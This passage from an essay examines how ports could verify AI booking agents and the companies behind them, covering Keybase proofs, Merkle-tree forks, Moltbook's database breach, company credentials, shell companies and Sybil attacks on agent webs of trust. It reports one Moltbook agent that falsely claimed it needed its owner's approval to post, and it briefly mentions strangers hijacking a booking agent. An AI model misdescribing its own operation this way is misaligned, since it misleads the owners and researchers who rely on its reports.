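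The tweet also remains useful after Tarn replaces all its keys. It contains the hash of link 3, and each link contains the hash of the one before it, so the tweet commits Tarn to the whole chain up to that point. It cannot commit Tarn to links that don't exist yet, but each new key gets its authority from an earlier one. Link 2 authorizes B, and B authorizes C. The port can therefore trace a key that Tarn created years later back to the tweet. O'Connor considers this flexibility the main benefit of the design. He adds that the design also prevents a fraud. If a proof named only a key, a thief could attach the stolen key to their own Keybase account and present the victim's old post as theirs.

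A long chain takes time to download. Coyne's chain had reached about 6 megabytes when Keybase designed a second version of the format. Users now sign a short outer link containing the hash of the full statement, and clients can skip the statements they don't need. In Keybase's example, the full statement is 2.4 kilobytes and the outer link is 75 bytes.

### The booking agent's key

Every key in a Keybase account has the same powers, so any device can add or revoke any other, including the first. In his MIT lecture, *Managing Teams and Keys with Keybase*, Krohn justifies this by pointing out that everyone loses phones and laptops, and that people are most likely to discard their oldest device.

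This is sensible for a person with a phone and a laptop, but dangerous for Tarn. Key C is on a server that handles messages from strangers. If a stranger hijacks the agent and gains use of C, they can revoke B, add their own key and lock Tarn out of its company account.

Tarn could avoid this by giving the booking agent its own account, tarn_booking, and proving that account through the company's website. For a website proof, the client looks for the signed statement in a file at a fixed address on the site. Keybase (2019) suggests that a family put all its members' proofs in one such file, and Tarn could do the same for the company and its agents. Someone who hijacked the agent could then take over tarn_booking but not the company's account, and Tarn could delete the agent's proof from the file. This still wouldn't limit what the agent may book. Also, with three hundred copies of the agent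 in one account, any copy could revoke the rest.

After a first successful booking, the port could also "follow" the agent's account. Its client would sign a snapshot of the agent's keys and proofs, add it to the port's own chain and warn the port if anything later changed. Krohn compared following to PGP's web of trust, but a follower records what their client found and doesn't promise that the account is honest. Keybase's user guide says that an account with many followers is more trustworthy, because faking dozens of these records would be "virtually impossible". This is overconfident, because a Sybil attacker could open dozens of accounts that all follow a false Tarn. The age of the records is harder to fake than their number, because each contains a summary of the directory from when it was signed, but an impostor as patient as Jia Tan could open the accounts years ahead.

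### One root for every chain

Nobody can alter or remove a link in the middle of Tarn's chain without breaking the hashes after it. But someone who controls the server can leave out the most recent links. If Tarn revokes key C in link 7, the server could send the port only the first six links, which form a valid chain.

Keybase guards against this with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with one value, the root, at the top. Each user has a leaf containing the hash of the last link in their chain. The server combines neighbouring values and hashes them, then repeats this with the results until only the root remains. It then signs and publishes the root.

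A directory of four companies shows how this works. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function that combines two numbers *a* and *b* into the remainder when 7*a* + 3*b* is divided by 97. The leaves are arbitrary numbers standing in for the hashes of the four companies' latest links.

| Value | Before Tarn's revocation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's leaf | 12 | 58 |
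| Brack Line's leaf | 45 | 45 |
| Quill Marine's leaf | 30 | 30 |
| Oster's leaf | 81 | 81 |
| Tarn and Brack Line combined | 25 | 56 |
| Quill Marine and Oster combined | 65 | 65 |
| Root | 79 | 5 |

Only Tarn's chain has changed, but this changes the root too. To check Tarn's entry, the port's client hashes the last link it has received and gets 58. The server supplies the other two values, 45 and 65. The client combines 58 with 45 to get 56, and 56 with 65 to get 5, which matches the signed root. If the server had left out the revocation, the client would have started from 12 and got 79.

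A cheat could easily find false values that produce the right root with the toy function, but this is infeasible with a real hash function. The check also remains short in a large directory. Keybase had 407,163 users in August 2019, according to Archive Team's *Keybase*, a page by volunteers who preserve websites. A tree that combined values in pairs would need 19 extra hashes to check one user. Keybase's tree has up to sixteen branches at each point, so it has fewer levels.

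### Two versions of the record

An intruder who takes over the server and its signing key can get round this check by keeping two trees. When Tarn revokes key C on Monday, the intruder shows Tarn the new tree, with root 5, but still shows Port Ellery the old one, with root 79. Both roots have valid signatures, and each client's calculation succeeds. Showing different people different versions of the same record is called equivocation, or forking.

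The intruder has to keep the two versions separate permanently. If Tarn adds link 8 on Tuesday, that link contains the hash of the revocation in link 7. The port's client would detect that link 7 was missing, so the intruder has to hide everything Tarn signs from then on. Statements by other companies can also expose the fork, because each contains the latest root that its signer has seen. The intruder can't switch the port to the true version undetected either. A Keybase client stores the last root it received and requires each new root to lead back to it through a series of pointers, and the true roots don't lead back to the false root that the port's client stored.

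If Tarn and the port ever compare roots over another channel, they will have two conflicting roots, both signed by the server, as evidence of the fraud. But this reveals the fraud only after it has happened. An intruder who wants to steal one crane booking needs the fork to last only an evening and may not care if someone discovers it a month later.

From 16 June 2014, Keybase recorded its roots in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger copied across many independent computers, so that strangers could compare them. It did this by sending small payments, which it never expected to recover, to addresses made from hashes of its signature on the root. On 20 January 2020 it switched to Stellar, another public ledger, where its servers paid a small sum to themselves and put the hash in the payment's memo field. A verifier could read the latest hash in the ledger, ask Keybase for the matching signed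 root, and follow the path down the tree to the end of Tarn's chain. To deceive both Tarn and the port, an intruder would have had to fork the ledger too.

Keybase called itself "unforkable" when it announced each ledger, but this was true only for people who checked the ledger. In February 2017, more than two years after the first entries in Bitcoin, O'Connor wrote that Keybase's own clients did not consult the blockchain. The company published sample code for the check, but users had to run it themselves. Keybase updated its tree about once a second but wrote to Stellar only about once an hour, so a fork lasting forty minutes might leave no trace there. The ledger also records whatever is in the tree, including statements by someone who has stolen Tarn's key.

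### What the port still depends on

Port Ellery has to rely on the sites that host the proofs. If Twitter suspends Tarn's account, the proof fails although nothing is wrong with the key. Someone inside Twitter who could post as @TarnFreight could also link that Twitter account to a new Keybase account with their own key. Tarn can make this harder by adding proofs on its website and GitHub. If the port insists on seeing all three proofs, an impostor would have to control all three accounts or sites.

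The port also has to rely on its Keybase client, which does the checking. Keybase concedes in its documentation that "everything depends on the integrity of the Keybase clients". It published the client's source code and kept the key for signing updates offline, but people who used Keybase through its website didn't get the same protection and had to hope that users with the client would notice if the server misbehaved.

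The fork can be detected only if somebody compares roots. Keybase invited outsiders to run mirrors, independent copies of the directory that might eventually have been used to audit it, but it knew of no mirrors when it wrote its account of the system's security.

Finally, the port depends on the company that runs the server, which has never published the server's code. The company cannot forge Tarn's signature, but it can refuse to answer, and O'Connor admitted that it could also pretend a proof was missing. The signatures would still be valid, but a port that couldn't fetch them would have to turn Tarn away or take the booking on trust.

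### After the sale to Zoom

The video-calling company Zoom bought Keybase on 7 May 2020, mainly for its engineers' knowledge of encryption. Keybase told users in its announcement that its top priority was now to make Zoom more secure, that it had no specific plans for its own app, and that Zoom would decide Keybase's future.

Zoom has kept the service running, but other sites have lost interest. In April 2019, Keybase introduced an open system for proofs that any site could join. Its showpiece was Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, and 31 Mastodon communities had joined by the day of the announcement. Mastodon has since removed the feature because, according to its documentation, Keybase's development "has stalled entirely" since the sale. That is somewhat exaggerated, since APKMirror's *What's new in Keybase 5.5.0*, a download page, lists new versions of the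 Android app from April and June 2026. But Infosec.exchange's *How do I verify against my Keybase account?*, a help page from one Mastodon community, records that Keybase's public web hosting closed in early 2023.

| Proof | What has become of it |
|---|---|
| Website | Keybase's guide still offers it |
| Twitter, GitHub, Hacker News | The guide still offers them |
| Reddit | The guide still offers it, but a user reported in June 2024 that it failed |
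| Facebook | Keybase supported it in 2019, but the guide no longer mentions it |
| Mastodon | Mastodon has removed its side of the system |
| Coinbase | Ended in March 2017, when Coinbase closed its public payment pages |

The guide may be out of date, so some of these proofs may no longer work. Tarn would be safest with its own website, because no social network can change the page's format or close the account.

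A user whose proofs are in order can still lose access to the directory. Around the end of 2023, Keybase changed the certificate that clients use to recognise its server. An Arch Linux bug report, *Outdated. Update urgent or the package is useless*, warned that Arch's older copy of the client would stop working entirely unless it was updated. A port running that copy could not have looked up anyone, even though all the chains and tweets were intact.

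### FOKS and the single server

Krohn has since designed a successor without a central company. *The Federated Open Key Service (FOKS)* (Krohn, 2025) criticises Keybase for being "stuck on a single-provider model" and proposes a network in which anyone can run a server, as with email. The service is operating, and its code is public.

FOKS keeps Keybase's signature chains for users and teams. Each server has its own Merkle tree and should publish a new root within 15 seconds of a change. Each server also has a signature chain for its own keys and domain names, so it can replace a key without losing its identity. Tarn could run a server for its staff and agents, and would then no longer depend on Zoom's decisions about Keybase.

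But the port would then rely on a server that Tarn controls. If Tarn wanted to avoid paying for a crane, it could show the port one version of its record and a court another. The Merkle tree would make the two versions just as hard to maintain as on Keybase, but a server for one haulage company has few users who might notice the fork. Krohn recommends that clients occasionally check the server's entire series of roots. That would reveal a gap in one version, but clients would have to compare what they were shown to discover that there are two.

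FOKS also keeps chains private by default. Users of the same server cannot read each other's chains until one grants the other access, and leaves are placed at random in the tree so that users with neighbouring leaves cannot tell when someone's keys change. A company might prefer this to Keybase, which publishes the names of its users' devices and the people they follow. But for a first booking, the port needs to read the chain of a company it has never met, so Tarn would have to open its chain before the agent made contact.

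Krohn's design also allows for keys with different powers, with an owner's key able to do more than an administrator's, which can do more than a reader's. Tarn could in principle give its booking agent a key with fewer powers than its head office's, so that a hijacked agent couldn't lock the company out. So far, though, every device in a user's account has an owner's key, and Krohn says only that he plans to relax this.

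### Keyoxide and proofs without a directory

Keyoxide, an open-source project, uses Keybase-style social proofs without Keybase's directory. Users put links to their accounts inside their own PGP key and display the key's fingerprint on each account. A verifier's software reads the links, visits each account and looks for the fingerprint. *OpenPGP proofs* describes this method as similar to Keybase but decentralised. Keyoxide's instruction page *Keybase* also describes a newer profile format that doesn't require a PGP key.

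Tarn could publish its agent's key in this way on its own website, and Port Ellery could check it without asking any central company. But no shared record would show whether the port has the latest version of the key, so a server could withhold a revocation without leaving evidence. That weakness led Krohn to build an append-only record. The posts also contain the fingerprint of one particular key, so Tarn would have to edit every post if it replaced that key. On Keybase, it could change all its keys without editing its old tweet.

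Keyoxide depends on other sites as much as Keybase does. In the Keyoxide forum thread *Twitter verification failing*, lametti reported that a proof had stopped working although the tweet was still there, and another user suspected a change in how Twitter answered requests. Keyoxide also supports the social network Bluesky, but users have to publish a post that appears in their followers' feeds. Keytrace, a newer tool, instead stores its claims as records in the user's Bluesky data, which keeps them out of followers' feeds and gives software a fixed format to read.

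### Key transparency in messaging services

The append-only record has spread much further than the social proofs. Krohn writes of "widespread adoption" in Signal, WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage, where engineers call it key transparency. When someone sends a message, their phone requests the recipient's public key from the provider, and a dishonest provider could supply a false one. Key transparency makes the provider commit to everyone's keys in one log. The sender's phone can check that the key it received is in the log, and the recipient's phone can check that the key logged for its owner is correct. To deceive both, the provider would have to fork the log.

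The phones do this in the background, so people are protected without knowing what a Merkle root is, whereas Keybase's users had to create proofs and check the ledger themselves. But the logs only connect a key to an account on one service, usually under a phone number, and Krohn complains that such identities are hard to audit. If Port Ellery received Tarn's booking over WhatsApp, it could be fairly sure it had the right key for the number, but it would still have to find out whose number it was.

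Each of these services also runs its own log for its own users, and in 2025 the IETF was still drafting a common standard. An association of ports and hauliers could set up a log for the freight trade without waiting for that standard. Tarn would register its booking agent's key there, and forty ports that looked up the same hauliers every day could compare roots automatically. If whoever ran the log showed Port Ellery an old version without Tarn's revocation, the port's software could detect this the next time it compared roots with a port that had the current version.

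## From a public account to a legally answerable organisation

With a Keybase proof, Port Ellery can establish that the key behind a booking belongs to whoever runs @TarnFreight. But if the containers never arrive, the port can recover the cost of its idle crew only from a person or company with an address where a court can send papers, assets the court can seize, and a legal duty to pay. A social media account, GitHub repository or domain name has none of these. X also lets people choose almost any unused name, so a swindler could open @TarnFreight before Tarn does.

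### Moltbook and the claimed agents

The closest thing to a large trial of social proof for AI agents took place on Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. Humans could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working continuously on its owner's computer.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined Moltbook, based on archived copies of the site's instructions to agents. The agent's software sent the site a single request without logging in, and a human then verified the agent by email and with a post on X. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of such a post: "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook". Moltbook then displayed the owner's X handle on the agent's profile.

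The post on X proves less than Keybase's similar tweet. A Keybase tweet contains the hash of a statement the user signed, so anyone can check which key it refers to. Moltbook's agents did not sign their posts, and logged in with API keys that the site issued and kept on file. Moltbook could see from the post on X who was claiming the agent, but everyone else had to trust Moltbook that a given message came from that agent.

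On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held API keys for 1.5 million registered agents, and that anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. The database also exposed the tokens and codes for claiming agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained credentials for other companies' services. The researchers confirmed that they could edit live posts. Moltbook closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact. The site was offline for about 44 hours, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), and every agent needed a new key when it returned.

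This was an ordinary database fault, and Moltbook could repair it by changing the access settings and replacing the keys. The fault would have done less damage if agents had signed their posts. A site that checks signatures needs to store only public keys, so a thief who copies the whole database can't sign as anyone. An intruder who can change the database could substitute new public keys, but Keybase's append-only record would reveal the substitution.

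The claiming procedure also had weaknesses that repairing the database could not fix. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so a short program could create millions of agents. It did not check that an agent was software, so a person could post as one with an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

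However, the average of 88 is misleading. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports that only 20,894 of roughly 1.6 million registered agents had posted anything by 2 February, which is close to the number of owners. By March, Zerhoudi and colleagues could examine 106,916 X handles attached to agents' profiles, and only eight had more than one agent. Most of the 1.5 million were probably idle entries created in bulk, while the typical active agent did not share its X handle.

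Moltbook's scheme could count X accounts but not people, so a person with fifty X accounts would appear in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data as fifty owners. The data therefore don't support their inference that Moltbook had no bot farms. In their own figures, 71.1% of the handles had neither a profile picture nor a biography, and the median number of followers was zero. Li found four Moltbook accounts that had produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second.

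### Trying to find the owners

Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) later tested the scheme, in effect, when they looked for owners to interview. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, they selected 1,494 agents that had been active in at least four different weeks. In August 2026, they looked up the X handles and followed any links to personal websites.

| Best way to reach the owner | Agents |
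|---|---|
| A usable email address | 58 |
| Only a direct message on X | 1,180 |
| None | 256 |

Most of the owners in the last row had X handles that were suspended or no longer existed under the same name. This was barely half a year after Moltbook opened, and the sample included only agents whose owners had kept them running. A court could learn more than a researcher by ordering X to disclose a phone number or internet addresses. But X doesn't require ordinary users to prove their legal names, so the court might trace the account only to a prepaid phone.

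Asking the agent is no substitute, because its answers can be wrong. When Lai and colleagues had owners put a set of questions to their agents, one agent wrote that it could not post replies without its owner's approval. The owner told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes Meta's Vishal Shah describing it as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Moltbook had tethered the agents to X accounts. Digital Today reports that a few days after the purchase, the site changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Users who agreed to this may well be liable, but the terms don't help anyone find them.

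*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, cites Moltbook as evidence that people fabricate agent identities. It recommends binding each agent to a human principal, with at most one root credential per person, so that others can see when several agents share a principal. For a company such as Tarn, the equivalent is a credential that leads to a registered legal entity.

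### What an organisation can offer as evidence

Tarn can show in several ways that it takes responsibility for its agent's key. They differ mainly in who has checked the company before the port receives the booking.

| Evidence | Who checks what | What a forger must do | What the port learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social account | The port's software checks that the account has posted the proof | Open an account with a plausible name, or break into Tarn's | One party controlled the key and the account |
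| Domain, with did:web | The port's software checks that the website lists the key | Register a similar domain, or break into Tarn's website | Whoever controls the website has published this key |
| Company register | A registrar checks the company's filings, sometimes barely | Quote Tarn's number, or register a company with a similar name | A company exists, with an address and usually named directors |
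| Extended-validation certificate | A certificate authority checks the company, its address, its control of the domain and the applicant's authority | Deceive the authority, or form a real company with a confusing name | A named legal entity controls the website |
| Verifiable legal entity identifier | An accredited issuer checks the company and the people who represent it | Deceive the issuer, steal a representative's key, or use a shell company | A named company, and often a named person in a stated role, stands behind a signature |

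A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that its owner can create without applying to a central registry for identities. Software can look it up to find the owner's public keys. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, approved the format in 2022. Different kinds of DID keep the keys in different places, and did:web, one of the simplest, uses an ordinary website. Tarn's agent might have the identifier

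did:web:tarnfreight.example:agents:booking

The port's software treats the first part after "did:web" as a domain and the rest as folders. It connects to tarnfreight.example and fetches a file called did.json from the folder "agents/booking". The file lists the agent's public keys, which the software uses to check the signature on the booking. This can take well under a second. Tarn can publish three hundred such files almost as easily as one.

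did:web depends on the central system that allocates domain names, even though DID stands for "decentralized identifier". If Tarn forgets to renew its domain, a stranger can register it. The file also has no built-in history, so someone who broke into Tarn's web server could replace the key on Monday and restore the original on Tuesday, and the port would have no chain of earlier statements to compare.

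Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, call this kind of evidence "identity by implication". Both have a professional interest in the subject: Fisher heads Integra Ledger, a technology company, and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association. They consider a key linked to a domain weaker than a signed attestation but far more practical for routine dealings. That is reasonable where the port already knows the domain. If Tarn's invoices have come from tarnfreight.example for ten years, a key on that website is very probably Tarn's. On a first booking the port has no such history, so a key on tarn-freight.example would look just as credible.

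A company register identifies a legal entity, but most registers don't list companies' public keys. Anyone can copy Tarn's registration number into a booking. Somebody at the port could write to Tarn's registered address to ask whether the key belongs to the company, but that takes days.

An extended-validation (EV) certificate makes part of this connection in advance. Before issuing one, a certificate authority confirms that the company exists, verifies its address, and checks that the applicant controls the domain and may act for the company. The certificate gives the company's name, registration number and place of incorporation. If Tarn's website has one, the port's software can go from the certificate to the website, then to the did.json file, and then to the key that signed the booking.

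In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed the limits of this by setting up a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtaining an EV certificate in that name. The well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll spent $177 and less than an hour. Everything in the certificate was true, but browsers at the time displayed the company's name prominently, and a visitor could easily have mistaken his site for the other Stripe's. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in 2019. The port's software could avoid this confusion by comparing registration numbers instead of names, but only if someone had supplied the right number.

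The legal entity identifier, or LEI, is a 20-character code that identifies a company worldwide. Regulators promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they had struggled to work out which firms owed money to which. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the organisations that issue the codes, and those organisations check each applicant's details against official records. A company's public LEI record may also name its parent, which could reveal that a single holding company owns several of the port's introducers.

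LEIs are public, so a swindler can quote Tarn's. GLEIF's verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds signatures. GLEIF signs a credential for an accredited issuer, which checks Tarn and its representatives and then signs a credential for the company. Further credentials can name people and their roles, such as Tarn's head of bookings, who can then sign a statement that names the agent's key. The port's software can follow the signatures back to GLEIF, which the port has to accept as the root of trust for this purpose.

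Each of these company credentials ultimately depends on a person's claim that they may act for the company. Fisher and McCormack think identity checks fail most often in linking a person to an organisation. They cite FBI figures showing more than $2.9 billion in reported American losses in 2023 from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as executives or suppliers to divert payments. A fraudster who could persuade Tarn's staff to send a payment might also persuade them to approve a new agent key.

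### The shell company problem

A fraudster can produce all of this evidence without forging it. They can form a real company with no assets, give it a domain and credentials, and let its agent make bookings until complaints arrive.

Forming such a company without revealing the owner has often been easy. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. The firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Some countries have since tightened their rules. Britain began requiring new company directors to verify their identity in November 2025. The United States loosened its rules in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their real owners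 to it. An LEI issuer or certificate authority that relies on official records can hardly know more about a company's owners than those records contain.

Fisher and McCormack hope to make fraud difficult again by combining four layers of evidence, covering the human, the organisation, the agreement and the agent's authority. They argue that a bad actor would have to compromise all four at once. This works against a forger, but much less well against a shell company. A hired director can show a real passport, the company is registered and has authorised its agent, and the agreement is genuine even if the company later fails to pay.

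Money can protect the port where identity fails. Suppose a swindler spends *c* on a company and its credentials, gains *g* from each false booking, and makes *n* bookings before ports stop accepting them. The fraud is profitable if

*n* × *g* > *c*

If ports also insist on a bond *b*, a sum that the company deposits and loses if it cheats, the condition becomes

*n* × *g* > *c* + *b*

With *c* at €500 and *g* at €2,000, a single booking pays for the company. A bond of €50,000 raises the number of bookings needed to 26. The bond might deter the swindler, but it would not be enough to compensate the victims. If 26 ports each lost €20,000, it would cover less than a tenth of the €520,000 total. Port Ellery would be safer with a separate deposit for each booking, but deposits tie up cash, which large hauliers can spare more easily than small honest ones.

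Insurance needs less cash. Quill Marine, the insurer, could sign a statement promising to pay up to €20,000 for any missed booking that carries the agent's signature. Port Ellery would then need to know only that Quill Marine could be relied on to pay, and Quill Marine would have a strong reason to investigate Tarn before signing. But insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, which is the case that worries the port, so the port would need a guarantee worded to pay even then.

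Payment systems offer a cheaper version of the same protection. Fisher and McCormack note that an agent paying through a regulated processor such as Stripe is covered by identity checks that banks have already made, while one paying from a private cryptocurrency wallet is not. Card networks are adapting to agents. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and Reid and colleagues report that the merchant and the banks involved can each see that an agent made the purchase. If the port took a deposit this way, it would hold the money, and a bank would know who the payer was.

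Lawmakers could also make the company that hosts an agent, or the platform where it trades, pay when the operator can't. Hosts would then have to vet their customers or charge them for the risk. Moltbook's new terms instead make users responsible, though the site cannot reliably identify them. Host liability would not cover operators who run agents on their own machines, which is what OpenClaw is designed for.

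Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it bore the A-corp's digital certificate, so Port Ellery would not have to work out separately which company was responsible for the signature. The A-corp would also have its own assets to lose. Its owners could be responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but if the A-corp had spent its money, the port would be in much the same position as with any other insolvent company.

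### Official credentials for companies and agents

Governments are working on digital credentials for companies and identity for AI agents largely in separate projects. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed European Business Wallets, which companies could use to prove their identity, sign documents and authorise representatives across the EU. Public authorities would have to accept the wallets, but companies could choose whether to use them. Such a wallet would help a port in Rotterdam check a haulier from Poland. The haulier would still have to sign a statement linking its agent's key to the wallet, and a port in Chile would not have to accept the wallet or the statement.

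In the United States, NIST's draft concept paper on agent identity is part of its broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026. Fisher and McCormack describe this as the first authoritative government engagement with the problem. Companies had already begun releasing their own identity systems for agents. In April, Fisher and McCormack wrote that every major cloud provider had released one within about eighteen months, and that no two shared a common standard. China's national identity layer for agents has a more unified design.

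Reid and colleagues doubt that any single authority could cover the open internet. There are too many agents in too many jurisdictions, and nobody has the standing to compel all of them to register. Cloud companies can issue credentials to agents on their own platforms but have no incentive to issue them to agents on other platforms. A voluntary scheme therefore reaches only the operators who join it. Reid and colleagues still advise companies to give their agents DIDs and signed credentials, because counterparties who use the same standards can then verify them.

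They are right about the internet as a whole, but Port Ellery controls bookings that hauliers want. It can refuse any booking without a recognised company credential and accept that it will lose some honest customers. It could also vary the requirement with the amount at risk, as Fisher and McCormack recommend. A key on a known domain might be enough to book a lorry parking space, while a booking for forty containers and a crane would require a vLEI or a deposit.

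### Operators who want to stay pseudonymous

Tarn may have good reasons not to put its name on every booking. A competitor who learned which ports Tarn used, and when, could work out who its customers were. The port needs Tarn's name only if something goes wrong.

A hash can keep the name hidden until then. Tarn picks a long random number *r* and puts the following value in its booking:

*h* = SHA-256(company name, registration number, *r*)

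Including *r* makes it infeasible for the port to identify the company by hashing every entry in the register and looking for a match. In a dispute, Tarn reveals its name, its number and *r*, and the port recalculates *h* to check them. Tarn can also choose a new *r* for each booking, so ports comparing their records can't tell from *h* that two bookings came from the same company.

A swindler would hash an invented name or refuse to reveal anything. So a trustworthy custodian has to check the company beforehand, keep the name and *r*, and sign *h*. By signing, the custodian would assure the port that it knows who the operator is and will disclose this under agreed conditions. China's two-agency system works on a similar principle.

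European law already allows a version of this for individuals. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures, a certificate may show a pseudonym instead of the signer's name if it is marked as one. Before issuing a qualified certificate, the highest grade, the provider must verify who the person is. Companies use electronic seals instead of signatures, and a qualified certificate for a seal must state the company's name. A self-employed haulier could therefore sign under a pseudonym, but Tarn would have to name itself to use a qualified seal.

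Domain registration shows the effect of poor identity checks. Since 2018, most registrars have hidden domain owners' personal details from public searches, though they may disclose them in response to a legal demand. If a registrar accepted a false name when the domain was registered, it can disclose only that name.

The parties also have to agree on who may open the record. If a complaint is enough to open it, Tarn's competitors will file complaints to unmask it. If the port needs a judgment from a foreign court, it may wait a year, and the shell company will be gone. An arbitrator could instead order disclosure after an invoice has gone unpaid for, say, thirty days, and give Tarn a chance to object. The custodian would have to keep the records secure. Agent owners on Moltbook expected the site to keep their email addresses private, but a wrong database setting exposed them.

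A deposit can make disclosure unnecessary. If the port holds enough to cover the cost of the idle crew, it can keep the money without learning who Tarn is. It would still need the name if the loss exceeded the deposit, or if it wanted to warn other ports about the company. A warning may be needed because a swindler who forfeits one deposit can return the next day with a new key.

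## When agents vouch for one another

A swindler who comes back with a new key has no record to show Port Ellery, but can still bring references. Other agents could sign statements in the swindler's favour, much as PGP users sign one another's keys. Most PGP users never bothered to sign keys, but agents probably would do so more readily, because an agent can read a document, sign a statement about it and send it within a second.

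GnuPG's rule of accepting a key signed by three partly trusted introducers works only if introducers are hard to invent and make mistakes independently. People roughly meet both conditions. A person who signs keys has a name, acquaintances and limited time, and inventing a convincing fake takes work. But creating an agent takes only a key pair and a copy of a program. Tarn Freight already runs three hundred copies of its booking agent and could start three thousand more in an afternoon.

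Agents' mistakes are also likely to coincide. Tarn's copies share their instructions and records, so a forged extract from a company register that deceives one will probably deceive the rest. Agents from different companies may also run on the same language model. Suppose each of three agents has a one in ten chance of accepting a particular forgery, and half of that risk comes from a weakness in a model that all three use. The forgery then deceives all three about one time in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for independent introducers. Adding a hundred more agents on the same model would hardly reduce that risk. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can observe from outside how far agents on the open internet rely on the same models, so the port can't correct for this either.

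Reid and colleagues also imagine an agent that looks up an unfamiliar agent in a shared pool of reputation scores. The scores come from agents' reports about one another, so agents that benefit from high scores can inflate them, and no operator is responsible for the result.

### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Microsoft researcher John Douceur considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. He showed that unless a central authority certifies identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions he thought unrealistic for a large network.

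A verifier might, for example, send every newcomer a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. Someone with a thousand computers can then pass as up to a thousand parties. This limit holds only if the verifier tests everyone at the same time, because otherwise one computer can solve several puzzles in turn.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem, because if a verifier accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted members vouch, *q* dishonest members can bring in as many false members as they like. If the verifier raises *q* from two to five, the attacker needs five insiders to begin with, but can then still add an unlimited number of false members.

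PGP largely avoids this because its users rate introducers by hand. If Port Ellery let a program assign the ratings, Douceur's argument would apply in full.

### PANDA and its thousand agents

*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a system in which agents from different organisations find one another, form small teams and divide up a task. The system has no central registry, and a web of trust determines which agents may work together. As far as Laws and Nita-Rotaru know, nobody had used a web of trust to govern agents based on language models before.

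An agent joins when one or more existing members certify it. The newcomer first proves its identity outside the system, for example at a key-signing party. The certificate then contains

(public key, identity, capabilities, time of issue, signature)

and the signature covers the other four items. A certifier therefore signs the newcomer's list of skills as well as its name, which a PGP user doesn't do. Agents pass the certificates around, and each builds up a partial map of who has certified whom.

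Every agent chooses an anchor and a depth *n*. The anchor can be the agent itself or one of the founding members, called genesis nodes. If *T*₀ contains only the anchor, then

*T*ₖ = *T*ₖ₋₁ plus every agent with a valid certificate from a member of *T*ₖ₋₁

and the agent trusts everyone in *T*ₙ. At a depth of three, it trusts those whom the anchor certified, those whom they certified, and one further round. PGP's private ratings have disappeared. Anyone in the set before the last round counts as an introducer, and a single certificate from any of them is enough.

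Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated a network with five genesis nodes and 1,000 agents that joined over 60 seconds, each collecting two certificates from randomly chosen members. For another 30 seconds, an average of one agent joined and one left every second. With a genesis node as anchor and a depth of three, an agent trusted nearly 70% of the others still running. With itself as anchor, it trusted nearly 100 agents, or about a tenth. When there was one genesis node and each newcomer needed only one certificate, an agent using the genesis node as anchor also trusted only about 100. Adding a third certificate helped less than adding a second, so Laws and Nita-Rotaru suggest two as a default.

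The wide coverage therefore depends on everyone starting from the same few founders, much as the Linux kernel's developers start from Torvalds. In Zimmermann's original plan, each user starts from themselves, which corresponds to the one-tenth result.

The simulation also leaves out the effort of checking identities. A thousand agents with two certificates each require about 2,000 checks, or 33 a second over one minute. A program can sign keys that fast, but people at a key-signing party can't check identities at that rate. If the agents had checked one another's identities themselves, their shared mistakes would have mattered.

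*PANDA* reports a precision above 99% in every configuration. Precision here is the share of trusted agents that are still running, so it doesn't measure how many identities are false, and the simulation contained no attackers. Suppose an agent trusts 700 others, of which 695 are running, giving a precision of 99.3%. If an attacker gets it to trust 700 false agents as well and keeps them all running, precision rises to 99.6%.

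False agents would not be hard to add, because two dishonest members could give each one the two certificates it needs, as in Douceur's argument with *q* = 2. For an agent that uses a depth of three, one dishonest member within two steps of the anchor is enough, because everyone that member certifies is within three steps. A smaller depth would keep out some of these false agents, but also many honest ones.

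### NostrAgent's trust formula

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, score agents instead of sorting them into trusted and untrusted. Their system runs on Nostr, a network of independent servers that store and forward signed messages, and also handles key replacement, delegation and payment. An agent can publish a signed statement that another agent has a certain capability, with a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. To score a stranger, the verifier's software follows chains of these statements from agents that its operator trusts already. A chain of *n* steps has the strength

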